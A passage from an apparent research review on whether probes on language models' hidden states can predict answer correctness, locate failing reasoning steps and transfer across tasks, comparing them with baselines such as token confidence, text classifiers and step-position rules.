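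Kirin then generated responses to 599 new questions and cut them all after 48 tokens, the longest cut at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer, according to a detector Kirin had fixed in advance. Kirin chose this length without using correctness labels. The probe took the hidden states averaged over the prompt and these 48 tokens. On the 412 test responses that had not yet stated an answer, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a classifier trained on the tokens' mean and minimum log-probability. The 95% interval for the difference was wide, from 0.129 to 0.365, largely because only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong.

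The output baseline was weak, though, since two summary numbers leave out much of what the output probabilities contain.

### Adding difficulty to the baseline

The two log-probabilities are also weak measures of how hard the question is. After seeing the first result, Kirin found that prompt length and proof depth (the number of rules the model has to apply) alone had an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore fixed a new analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 harder questions. This analysis added six properties of each question to the baseline: the prompt length, the proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

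| Predictor after 48 tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states to a baseline of log-probabilities alone gave a gain of 0.153. When the baseline also included the question features, the gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin repeated this analysis with 31 random ways of breaking ties when assigning questions to folds, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. The hidden states probably add something across questions, but this test isn't enough to establish that.

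Kirin told the baseline which option is correct because the hidden states contain this information. On the first set of questions, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose, then applied it to 155 wrong answers. The probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own choice only 17.4%. Most of the model's answers are correct, so a probe trained to predict its choice can learn to predict the correct option instead. If the model does better when the correct option is "true" than when it is "unknown", a correctness probe could use information about the correct option to recognise easier questions.

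### Two answers to the same question

On the second set, the probe scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%). The log-probabilities and question features did so in 52%. Across all 237 available pairs, with each answer scored by a probe not trained on its question, the figure was 71%. Some of the signal therefore depends on the particular answer, not only on the question.

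That signal seems to mostly reflect when the model gives its final answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong response reached its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. This would be expected if the hidden states contained an early sign that the model would answer soon. Choosing the response with the later final answer would work better than the probe, but only once both answers had appeared. The probe may therefore be predicting the length of the response, even though the fixed cut hides it. Kirin checked the timing only after the main result was known, so this explanation needs testing on new data.

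The visible text contains much of the same information. Kirin fine-tuned the language models DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5 1.5B to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens.

| Predictor | First set, across questions | Second set, across questions | Second set, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
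| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

The hidden states appear to contain far more than the text when Qwen is the only reader, but there is no clear difference when DeBERTa is used instead. A much simpler classifier, based on the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, scored only 0.641 across the first set of questions but ranked 75% of the second set's 73 test pairs correctly. The readers' results can also depend on how the answers are labelled. When Kirin labelled the first set by the first final answer in each text instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

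Other studies also disagree about whether the visible text predicts correctness better than hidden states do. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, surface features of the text beat the probes, with an AUROC of 0.947 compared with 0.818 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. *ROM* (2026), a study of how to stop models from overthinking, found that hidden states in Qwen3 8B separated the endings of correct and incorrect solutions, while a classifier on the words was near chance. Kirin's results suggest repeating that comparison with a fine-tuned reader before concluding that the text lacks the signal.

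### Unresolved tests and failed uses

Kirin could not establish the within-question result elsewhere. On GSM8K, the model's final answers were correct about 95% of the time, so 2,000 problems gave few errors. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). Across questions, the hidden states added 0.059 to a baseline of token confidence and problem features, but the interval included zero. On a second version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs of logic answers correctly (interval 46% to 67%), and more than half of that model's responses never reached a final answer. The positive evidence comes from one model on one artificial task, though these results don't rule out a signal elsewhere.

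The probe helped somewhat in deciding which answers to trust. When Kirin accepted the 70% of logic answers that the probe scored highest just before the final-answer line, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it chose the same share using a baseline of surface features. The earlier probe, at 48 tokens, added nothing measurable once the baseline included how much the finished answers to the same question agreed with each other.

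None of Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers worked, though the tests were too small to rule out modest gains. The attempts included seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the hidden states, branching from slightly altered states, giving more loops to questions that a probe marked as hard, and training small add-on modules. One of the seven directions came from a module trained by reinforcement learning. With that direction, the model succeeded 47.9% of the time on 12 test tasks, compared with 45.8% with a random direction and 43.8% with no intervention.

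The repeated loops also let Kirin follow a signal through the computation of a single token. This part of the study used a different task, ranking finished candidate answers by quality. Choosing at random picks a best candidate 28% of the time, and choosing the longest answer does so 26% of the time. At layer 8, a probe picked a best candidate 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the last loop worked about as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first loop, so the first loop seems to hold a weak version of the same signal. A similar probe also worked on an ordinary transformer, so such a signal doesn't require looping.

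### Errors that inflated earlier results

An earlier paper by the same author, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), shows how large evaluation errors can be. The task was to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, not which was correct. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

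The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Let $s(A, B)$ be its score when reply $A$ comes before reply $B$, with a positive score meaning that it chooses $A$. The original test always put the preferred reply $c$ before the rejected reply $r$ and counted a positive $s(c, r)$ as a success. In a rerun of this test, the network was right 94.9% of the time, but only 19.2% of the time with the order reversed. Taking half the difference between the two orders,

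$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[s(c, r) - s(r, c)\bigr],$$

cancels a constant preference for the first position. If $s(c, r) = 1.0$ and $s(r, c) = 1.5$, for example, the result is −0.25. The original test would count this pair as a success, although the network gives the rejected reply more support in first place than it gives the preferred one.

Leakage inflated the linear probe's accuracy to 84.5%. Kirin built several rows of data from each pair of replies and then split the rows at random, so rows from the same pair fell in both the training and the test data. Splitting by pair lowered the accuracy to about 61%. Leakage doesn't always matter this much. When Subhnil and colleagues split their traces at random, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace, yet the probes' AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than with a split by problem. Measuring the effect of leakage requires running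 the stricter split.

Token limits can also corrupt the labels. In Kirin's first GSM8K test, the model could write at most 224 tokens. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, it marked 60.6% of answers as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong were therefore unfinished, and a probe could have predicted them by recognising problems that need long solutions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) recommends recording such answers as unfinished, with their correctness unknown. Dropping them would skew the remaining answers towards questions with short solutions.

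The marking method can also create a signal. Villuri and colleagues found that 15.7% of answers counted as correct when marked by keyword overlap, but 5.5% did when two language models marked them more strictly. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's wording and length, so anything related to either can predict the label.

### Baselines for a convincing study

To show that hidden states reveal whether a particular solution is correct, a study would need several comparisons, all using the same labels:

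1. A classifier trained on the output probabilities, preferably on the full logits, or at least on the whole sequence of token confidences.
2. A classifier trained on the question's length, subject, source and difficulty, and another trained on the question's text.
3. At least two fine-tuned language models that read exactly the text available to the probe.
4. A within-question comparison, with a check on whether answer length or timing explains the result.
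5. The agreement among sampled answers, if the score is meant for use after several answers are finished.

The study should also report how much the hidden states add to the strongest baseline, and make sure that the combined predictor uses both. Earlier versions of Kirin compressed thousands of hidden-state entries together with a handful of baseline features. This gave the baseline almost no weight, so the combined predictor scored the same as the hidden states alone. The study must also choose the layer without using the test data, as in *Why2Speak* (2026), which predicts a model's decisions about when to intervene.

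Deciding in advance how large a gain would matter also helps. Subhnil and colleagues required an improvement of 0.05 in AUROC, with an interval that excluded zero. The interval for their correctness probes excluded zero, but the improvement was smaller than 0.05. The sample also has to contain enough errors to detect such a gain, and Kirin's 59 wrong test answers on the second set were too few. Kirin's study comes closest to meeting all these requirements, but it lacks the comparison with the full logits.

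## Whether probes can find the step where a trace fails

Most of the probes so far judge a whole answer or a whole attempt. To repair a wrong solution, it would help to know which step contains the first mistake, or after which step the model no longer recovers. Small classifiers on a model's internal signals can detect mistaken steps fairly well, but no single probe has located the step after which the model no longer recovers better than a rule based on trace length.

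### The value of a partial trace

Let $s_t$ be the question together with the first $t$ steps of a trace. Its *continuation value* is the chance that the model, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer:

$$V_t = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid s_t).$$

Researchers estimate this value with rollouts. The model continues from $s_t$ several times, and the estimate is the share of continuations that end correctly. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes two methods for labelling steps, *Math-Shepherd* and *OmegaPRM*, that rely on such estimates.

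A low value at one step doesn't mean the trace is lost, because the model may still correct its mistake. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the *best reachable value*, the highest continuation value at the current step or any later one:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

The failing step is the first at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less.

For example, suppose the question asks for the sum of all real solutions of $\sqrt{x+6} = x$. The only solution is 3, but the model answers 1. The rollout counts below are invented.

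| Step | What the model writes | Correct rollouts out of 8 | Estimated value | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | squares both sides: $x + 6 = x^2$ | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | factors wrongly: $(x+3)(x-2) = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | corrects this to $(x-3)(x+2) = 0$ | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | accepts both 3 and −2 as solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | adds them to get 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

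The first mistake is at step 2, but the failing step is step 4, where the model accepts −2 without checking it in the original equation. Choosing the first step with the lowest estimate would give step 2. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, that simpler rule picked the failing step in only 15.4% of the relevant traces from the smaller model and 12.5% from the larger one. OmegaPRM uses a binary search to save rollouts, testing a middle step and then searching the earlier or later half. If it tested step 2 first, it would search the wrong half of this trace.

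Eight rollouts also give a rough estimate of the chance of success from a step. If the true chance is 20% and the rollouts are independent, all eight fail about 17% of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues applied this definition to Qwen3 4B and 8B, two open reasoning models. Each model generated 144,000 traces on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The researchers cut the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from about 60% of the steps in each incorrect trace. They then sorted the incorrect traces into three types, which they call capability gaps, PITs and near misses.

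| Failure type | Best reachable value | Share, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed by probe, 4B | Missed by probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved from the start | 0.1 or less at step 0 | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost partway | falls to 0.1 or less later | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Still recoverable | above 0.1 throughout | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

More than half of the failures therefore have no failing step to find. "Unsolved from the start" means only that almost no sampled continuations succeeded, and each continuation could add at most 4,096 tokens. The model might still solve some of these problems with more attempts or more tokens.

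Other studies also disagree about how often a failure has a particular location. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) removed a single token that seemed to trigger the failure and let the model continue from just before it. Every trace tested reached a correct answer at least once in 64 attempts. That standard is easy to meet, since a trace with a 5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise restarted traces from the last valid segment and recovered a substantial subset. But in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), the researchers could locate a false equation in only 32.9% of one model's failures, and about half of those had it in the first step. At most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning worth keeping.

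The last two columns of the table come from Subhnil and colleagues' confidence probe, a small transformer that takes hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at each step. They trained it to predict whether the final answer is correct. This is the probe whose AUROC of 0.81 was slightly higher than the text classifier's. A trace counts as missed if, at the final step, the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

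The miss rates overstate how poorly the probes perform. More than 80% of the traces were correct (just under 80% for the 4B model), so even a well-calibrated probe will give many incorrect traces a score above 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more of them. However, the cutoff alone doesn't explain the difference between the failure types. For the 8B model, the probe gave a random trace that was lost partway a higher score than a random recoverable one 76% of the time. After adjusting for length, difficulty, answer position and the value at step 0, the gap in miss rates was still 12.5 percentage points. For the 4B model it was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum that the researchers had set in advance for an effect.

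The definitions may explain why recoverable failures are easier to detect. At the end of a recoverable trace, some continuations are right and others wrong, so the answer is not yet settled. When a trace was lost partway, nearly every continuation from its end may give the same wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that, on trivia, probes detected scattered errors much better than repeated ones. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not measure the text classifier's miss rates by failure type, so the difference in detection may not be specific to hidden states.

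A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. For incorrect traces, the researchers trained it on the rollout success rate at each step instead of the final label. For the 8B model, it scored the trace lost partway above the recoverable one 40% of the time. Its training target encourages this reversal, because at the last step tested a recoverable trace has a success rate above 0.1 and a lost one does not. But the second probe could also use later steps when scoring earlier ones, and its training schedule was different, so the change in labels may not explain the whole reversal. The second probe was also slightly worse at detecting wrong answers, by about 0.025 in AUROC.

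It was harder to distinguish problems that were unsolved from the start from those where a trace went wrong partway. For the 8B model, a classifier on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline. The baselines instead used the question, the text of the trace, trace lengths and token log-probabilities. The same classifier reached 0.721 on transcoder activations, which are a sparse approximation of what the feed-forward networks compute. Transcoder activations have 40 to 64 times as many entries as the hidden states, and no one tested whether a random expansion of the same size would help as much.

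Another way to tell failures apart is to sample more attempts. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) chooses what to try next using three features of the distribution of a problem's failed attempts, not their text. This raised the rescue rate by 12.2% on problems where retrying alone was not enough.

### Locating the failing step

The failing step usually comes late. Its median position was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a length rule that always guesses the same fraction $f$ of the way through a trace of $L$ steps:

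$$\hat t = \mathrm{round}\bigl(f\,(L-1)\bigr).$$

With $f = 0.75$ and 21 steps, the guess is step 15. A guess counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step, so this one is correct if the trace fails at any step from 13 to 17. The researchers fitted $f$ on other problems.

| Probe | Model | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the failing step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
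| Trained on rollout success rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Trained on final answers | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Trained on rollout success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probe trained directly on the failing step was the best of these, but it did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. Adding entropy and four other statistics of the next-token probabilities to the probe trained on rollouts lowered its score to 34.0% for the 4B model and 40.5% for the 8B model. The confidence probe's score barely changed at the failing step. In the 8B model, it was 0.005 lower there than at steps in similar positions.

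The hidden states may still contain the information. Averaging five probes trained on the failing step beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. Averaging probes trained with different weights beat it by 1.7 points, but the interval included zero. The probes may therefore detect a little more than length.

Two problems with the data could also hide a signal. A processing error shifted the positions where the researchers saved hidden states, so for about half of the traces, the state saved for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not rerun the tests with the correct positions. The labels are also noisy. Labels from 16 rollouts agreed with labels from a larger set 75% of the time, and labels from 8 rollouts agreed 64% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues think the noise matters more than the shifted positions. No one knows how high a perfect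 probe could score against these labels.

Searching with rollouts found the failing step to within two steps in 80.4% of traces while testing only 6.6 steps per trace. This figure can't be compared with the probes' much lower scores, because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the failing steps.

### What the first part of a trace can determine

A probe that runs while the model is writing has a further problem, because the failing step depends on what the model writes later. In the example, the model factors the equation wrongly at step 2, corrects the mistake at step 3, and fails at step 4. If another trace had the same first two steps but never corrected the mistake, step 2 would be the failing step. The hidden states up to step 2 are identical in both traces, so no probe on them can correctly judge in both whether step 2 is the failing step.

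Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. Among incorrect traces, a function of $s_t$ can always give the exact best reachable value only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(V_t^* \mid s_t) = 0,$$

meaning that all the ways in which the trace could go on to fail have the same best reachable value. Otherwise, a probe can at best estimate the average. If 40% of the failures that begin with these two steps later reach a value of 0.5 and the rest stay at 0, the average is 0.2, which is wrong for every one of them.

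The continuation value $V_t$ doesn't have this problem, because it is an average over possible continuations and the text so far determines it. An ideal probe trained on final labels would estimate $V_t$ without rollouts, as long as the hidden states kept all the relevant information from the text.

However, the proof doesn't explain the failed localisation tests. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the variance, and their best probe had access to the complete trace, which determines the failing step. The proof would matter for a system meant to raise an alarm during generation.

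### Scoring each step for mistakes

A *process reward model* is usually a separate language model trained to score every step of a solution. Its training labels can come from people, another language model acting as a judge, or rollouts. These models often have billions of parameters, so running them takes a lot of compute.

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, trained a much smaller scorer, with 9.8 million parameters. The scorer was later named ReProbe, and the paper was accepted at the ACL conference in 2026. ReProbe takes signals that the main model has already computed for each token, passes them through a small transformer, averages over the tokens of a step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. For training, Qwen3 8B wrote three solutions to each of about 10,800 mathematics problems, and a judge that could see the correct answer labelled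 every step. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 in one version and the main model itself in the other. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels on 95% of the steps in a sample from PRM800K, a set of human-labelled mathematics solutions.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong steps. A perfect score is 1. Random guessing scores about the share of steps that are wrong, and that share is much higher in planning. The domain figures are averages over three datasets for mathematics, three for planning and two for question answering.

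| Score | Training labels | Maths | Planning | General questions | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Sequence probability | none | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | rollouts | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, PRM800K | people | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | rollouts and judge | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
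| ReProbe | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ReProbe | the model itself | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

ReProbe nearly matched the best process reward models overall, although they are about 750 times its size. It did worse than they did on mathematics, which they had all trained on, and better on planning. On general questions, another large reward model scored highest, at 0.45. Combining ReProbe with a reward model also helped. On the MATH dataset, the combination scored 0.613, while the better of the two alone scored 0.586. MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article from the university where part of the team works, reports that ReProbe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the reward models when guiding a search for solutions.

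This version of ReProbe takes as input the highest logits at each token and the attention weights on the one to three tokens before it. It doesn't use hidden states, so these results are not evidence for them. According to MBZUAI, the later version can use either these inputs or hidden states, and both kinds matched or beat the largest reward models on average. So a scorer without hidden states can find wrong steps well, and its large lead over sequence probability may come mostly from its labelled training data. The table has no untrained score that uses attention and no classifier trained on the logits alone.

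The metric also appears to rank the steps of all the solutions in a dataset together, so a probe can raise its score by recognising hard problems, without finding where a solution went wrong. A rule based on a step's position would be a useful baseline here too.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) tested a hidden-state detector on both separating right from wrong steps and finding the first mistake. The detector averages the last layer's states over each step and runs a small recurrent network over the whole trace. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with the first mistake marked, it separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.571 for token entropy. But it correctly identified the first mistake in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for entropy. On PRM800K, the figures were 92.9% for the detector and 43.8% for entropy, so the result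 depends heavily on the dataset.

They also built a second detector that is given the correct labels, as an upper bound on what could be detected from the hidden states. It scored 68.7% on ProcessBench. This bound is hard to interpret because the detector measures each step's distance from the average of the trace's correct steps, and each correct step is part of that average. If the states were random vectors unrelated to correctness and a trace had four correct steps, the expected squared distance from their average would be 0.75 times the variance for a correct step and 1.25 times the variance for a wrong one. Some of the apparent signal could therefore come from the labels.

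### Two definitions of a bad step

ReProbe's success is compatible with the failure of Subhnil and colleagues' probes because the two sets of labels mark different steps. In the worked example, a judge would mark step 2 as wrong, since the factorisation is false. Under the rollout definition, the failing step is step 4, because the trace recovers from step 2. In a long trace with many corrected mistakes, even a perfect detector of false statements could first flag a step far from the one from which the trace doesn't recover. A valid step may also lower the continuation value by leading into an approach that the model can't finish.

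The same difference arises in research on process reward models. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats correctness as a property of the step itself, and so regards rollout estimates as noisy labels for it. A strong model may recover from a false step that a weak one can't, which would give the same step two different labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that training on rollout labels typically gives worse reward models than training on labels from people or a language-model judge. Math-Shepherd's low scores in the table fit this finding, though it differs from the other models in more than its labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the correctness of past steps and the chance of future success could be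 unrelated. It describes DuaShepherd, a reward model that predicts the two separately and does better than one that predicts only future success.

The difference in labels probably does not explain everything. ReProbe's training solutions had at most 256 tokens, fewer than a single step in Subhnil and colleagues' traces, and its steps were single lines that a judge could check one at a time. Its labels were probably cleaner, and it did not have to beat a length rule. A direct comparison would label the same long traces in both ways and test hidden states, attention weights and logits on each set of labels, with step position as a baseline.

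## Whether a probe trained on one task works on another

Nearly all of these probes learn from labelled examples, and someone checking a model's answers to a new kind of question may have none. A probe trained on other questions would be useful if it still worked. Testing whether it does also gives evidence about how the model represents correctness. A probe trained on trivia should work on arithmetic if hidden states represent correctness in much the same way for every subject, but should fail if they contain only cues specific to each task, such as how familiar a name is.

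A probe may work on a new task because it detects a simple cue rather than a general representation of correctness. For example, wrong answers in both trivia and arithmetic may come with low token confidence, which a probe could learn to detect. To support the claim of a general representation, a probe must therefore predict correctness on the new task better than token confidence does, not just better than chance.

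### Angles between probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their weight vectors. The *cosine similarity* of $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert\,\lVert w_B \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions will be nearly at right angles. If each is written as a vector of length 1 with $d$ entries, the entries are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the cosine is the sum of $d$ terms, each about $1/d$ in size and random in sign. Most of these cancel, leaving a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Qwen2.5 7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 entries, this is about 0.017.

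Noise in the weights pulls the cosine similarity between two probes towards zero, even when they detect the same thing. If each probe has length 1 and consists of a shared direction with weight 0.4 plus independent noise, their cosine similarity is about 0.16.

Hidden states also vary much more in some directions than in others. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. But if the first entry of the state has a variance of 1 and the second, independent of it, a variance of 0.01, the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.98. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare probes by this correlation, using the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

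$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

The ordinary cosine between two probes is the same both ways, so it also can't explain why a probe might transfer well from one task to another but not back. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports such a case for probes that predict the result of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, while the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.587 on MNLI. Measuring transfer directly is a stronger test than measuring angles.

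### Seven datasets

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions on hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, taken from the end of each answer. Four of their seven datasets covered general topics, one covered biology, and two covered arithmetic and school mathematics. The baseline was a probe trained on the target dataset, not token confidence.

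Probes transferred among three of the general datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but usually not between those and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets still scored substantially lower on the seventh than probes trained on it. A more flexible predictor, which learned to route each answer to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better.

In the main experiment, which used Qwen, most cosines between the probe directions for two tasks were below 0.5. The main exception was the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine above 0.7 and good transfer. Across all pairs, cosine and transfer had a correlation of 0.59. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees and is about 30 times the value expected by chance, so some of the tasks with lower cosines may still share part of their direction. Azizian and colleagues call directions with cosines below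 0.5 nearly orthogonal, which is too strong.

They also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero, and found that most pairs of tasks had less than 15% overlap in the hidden-state entries used. This is weaker evidence that the tasks have different signals than it seems, because a sparse probe may select any of several entries that hold similar information. Two probes can therefore use different entries to detect the same signal.

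Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because the hidden states of different tasks form separate clusters. Separation alone can't lower a linear probe's AUROC on a task, because moving all of the task's states by the same amount shifts all their scores equally. But such a shift can make a threshold useless. When they tried to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task, the default thresholds accepted 34% on average, along with 52% of the right answers. A conservative method of setting the threshold accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones.

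### A direction from fifty questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, use a simpler probe. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they take the hidden state after the correct answer and subtract the average state after the wrong ones:

$$d_i = h(q_i, a_i) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} h(q_i, w).$$

Every state is first scaled to length 1. The average of the $d_i$ is the correctness direction, and the model's choice is the option whose state lies furthest along it. Choosing the layer requires more labelled questions.

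Subtracting the states for wrong answers is essential. Subtracting the state with no answer instead produced a direction that mostly reflected whether some answer was present. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B chose correctly 27.6% of the time with that direction, compared with 66.5% with the direction based on wrong answers.

The baseline was each option's length-normalised log-probability, which scored 44.4% for Gemma. Across five models, the direction beat this baseline by 9.7 to 32.0 percentage points on ARC. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a direction fitted to that dataset scored 72% to 81%, compared with 29% to 40% for log-probability. However, the baseline used no labels and scored each option without showing the model the others. A stronger output baseline would list the options together and compare the probabilities of their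 letters.

The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points relative to log-probability, when Armstrong and colleagues applied the ARC direction to other tasks.

| Test | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
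| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The direction did worse than log-probability on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most natural continuation of a text. Poor transfer only partly explains this, because a direction fitted to HellaSwag itself also did worse than log-probability for Gemma and Llama. Log-probability comes close to measuring how natural a continuation is, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues likewise found it better than probes at judging plausibility.

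Armstrong and colleagues attribute the pattern to separate directions for separate kinds of correctness. No cosine between their ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA directions exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17. But a low cosine is weak evidence for separate directions, because in Qwen2.5 1.5B the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points even though its cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16. The biology direction brought no gain. It was probably mostly noise, since MMLU provides only 10 to 30 labelled examples per subject for fitting.

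The ARC direction also failed to improve free-form answers. When it was used to choose among five model-written answers to each trivia question, 35.3% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever one was available. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change of format from short options to full sentences. The subject matter also changed, so this test can't separate the two effects.

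### Programs in a new benchmark or language

Studies of code can vary one factor at a time. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested 576 ways of obtaining a correctness direction, varying the method, prompt, token position, training data, benchmark and model. Each direction was used to pick the correct program out of four, so chance accuracy is 25%.

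| Source of the training pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

Ribeiro and colleagues expected cleaner training data to help, so they built pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberate fault and couldn't be told apart by style. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time. It picked the correct program out of four only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted to the benchmark's ordinary failures. On HumanEval, training on the pairs lowered accuracy much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%. Detecting a small fault in a known solution appears to be a different task from judging independent attempts. The team didn't rerun the comparison with token confidence, which earlier work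 had found weaker than a direction fitted to the same benchmark.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) did include that baseline. Two models wrote programs and then judged each one with a single "Yes" or "No". Token confidence was the probability of "Yes", and the probe used the hidden state from which the model produced its answer. The "paired direction" came from differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem. The "causal probe" used only six dimensions of the hidden state, chosen because copying them from one program's state to another's also transferred the verdict. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

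| Model and score | Same language | New language | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, paired direction | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causal probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.642 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.721 | 0.648 |
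| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss-20b, paired direction | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.676 | 0.618 |
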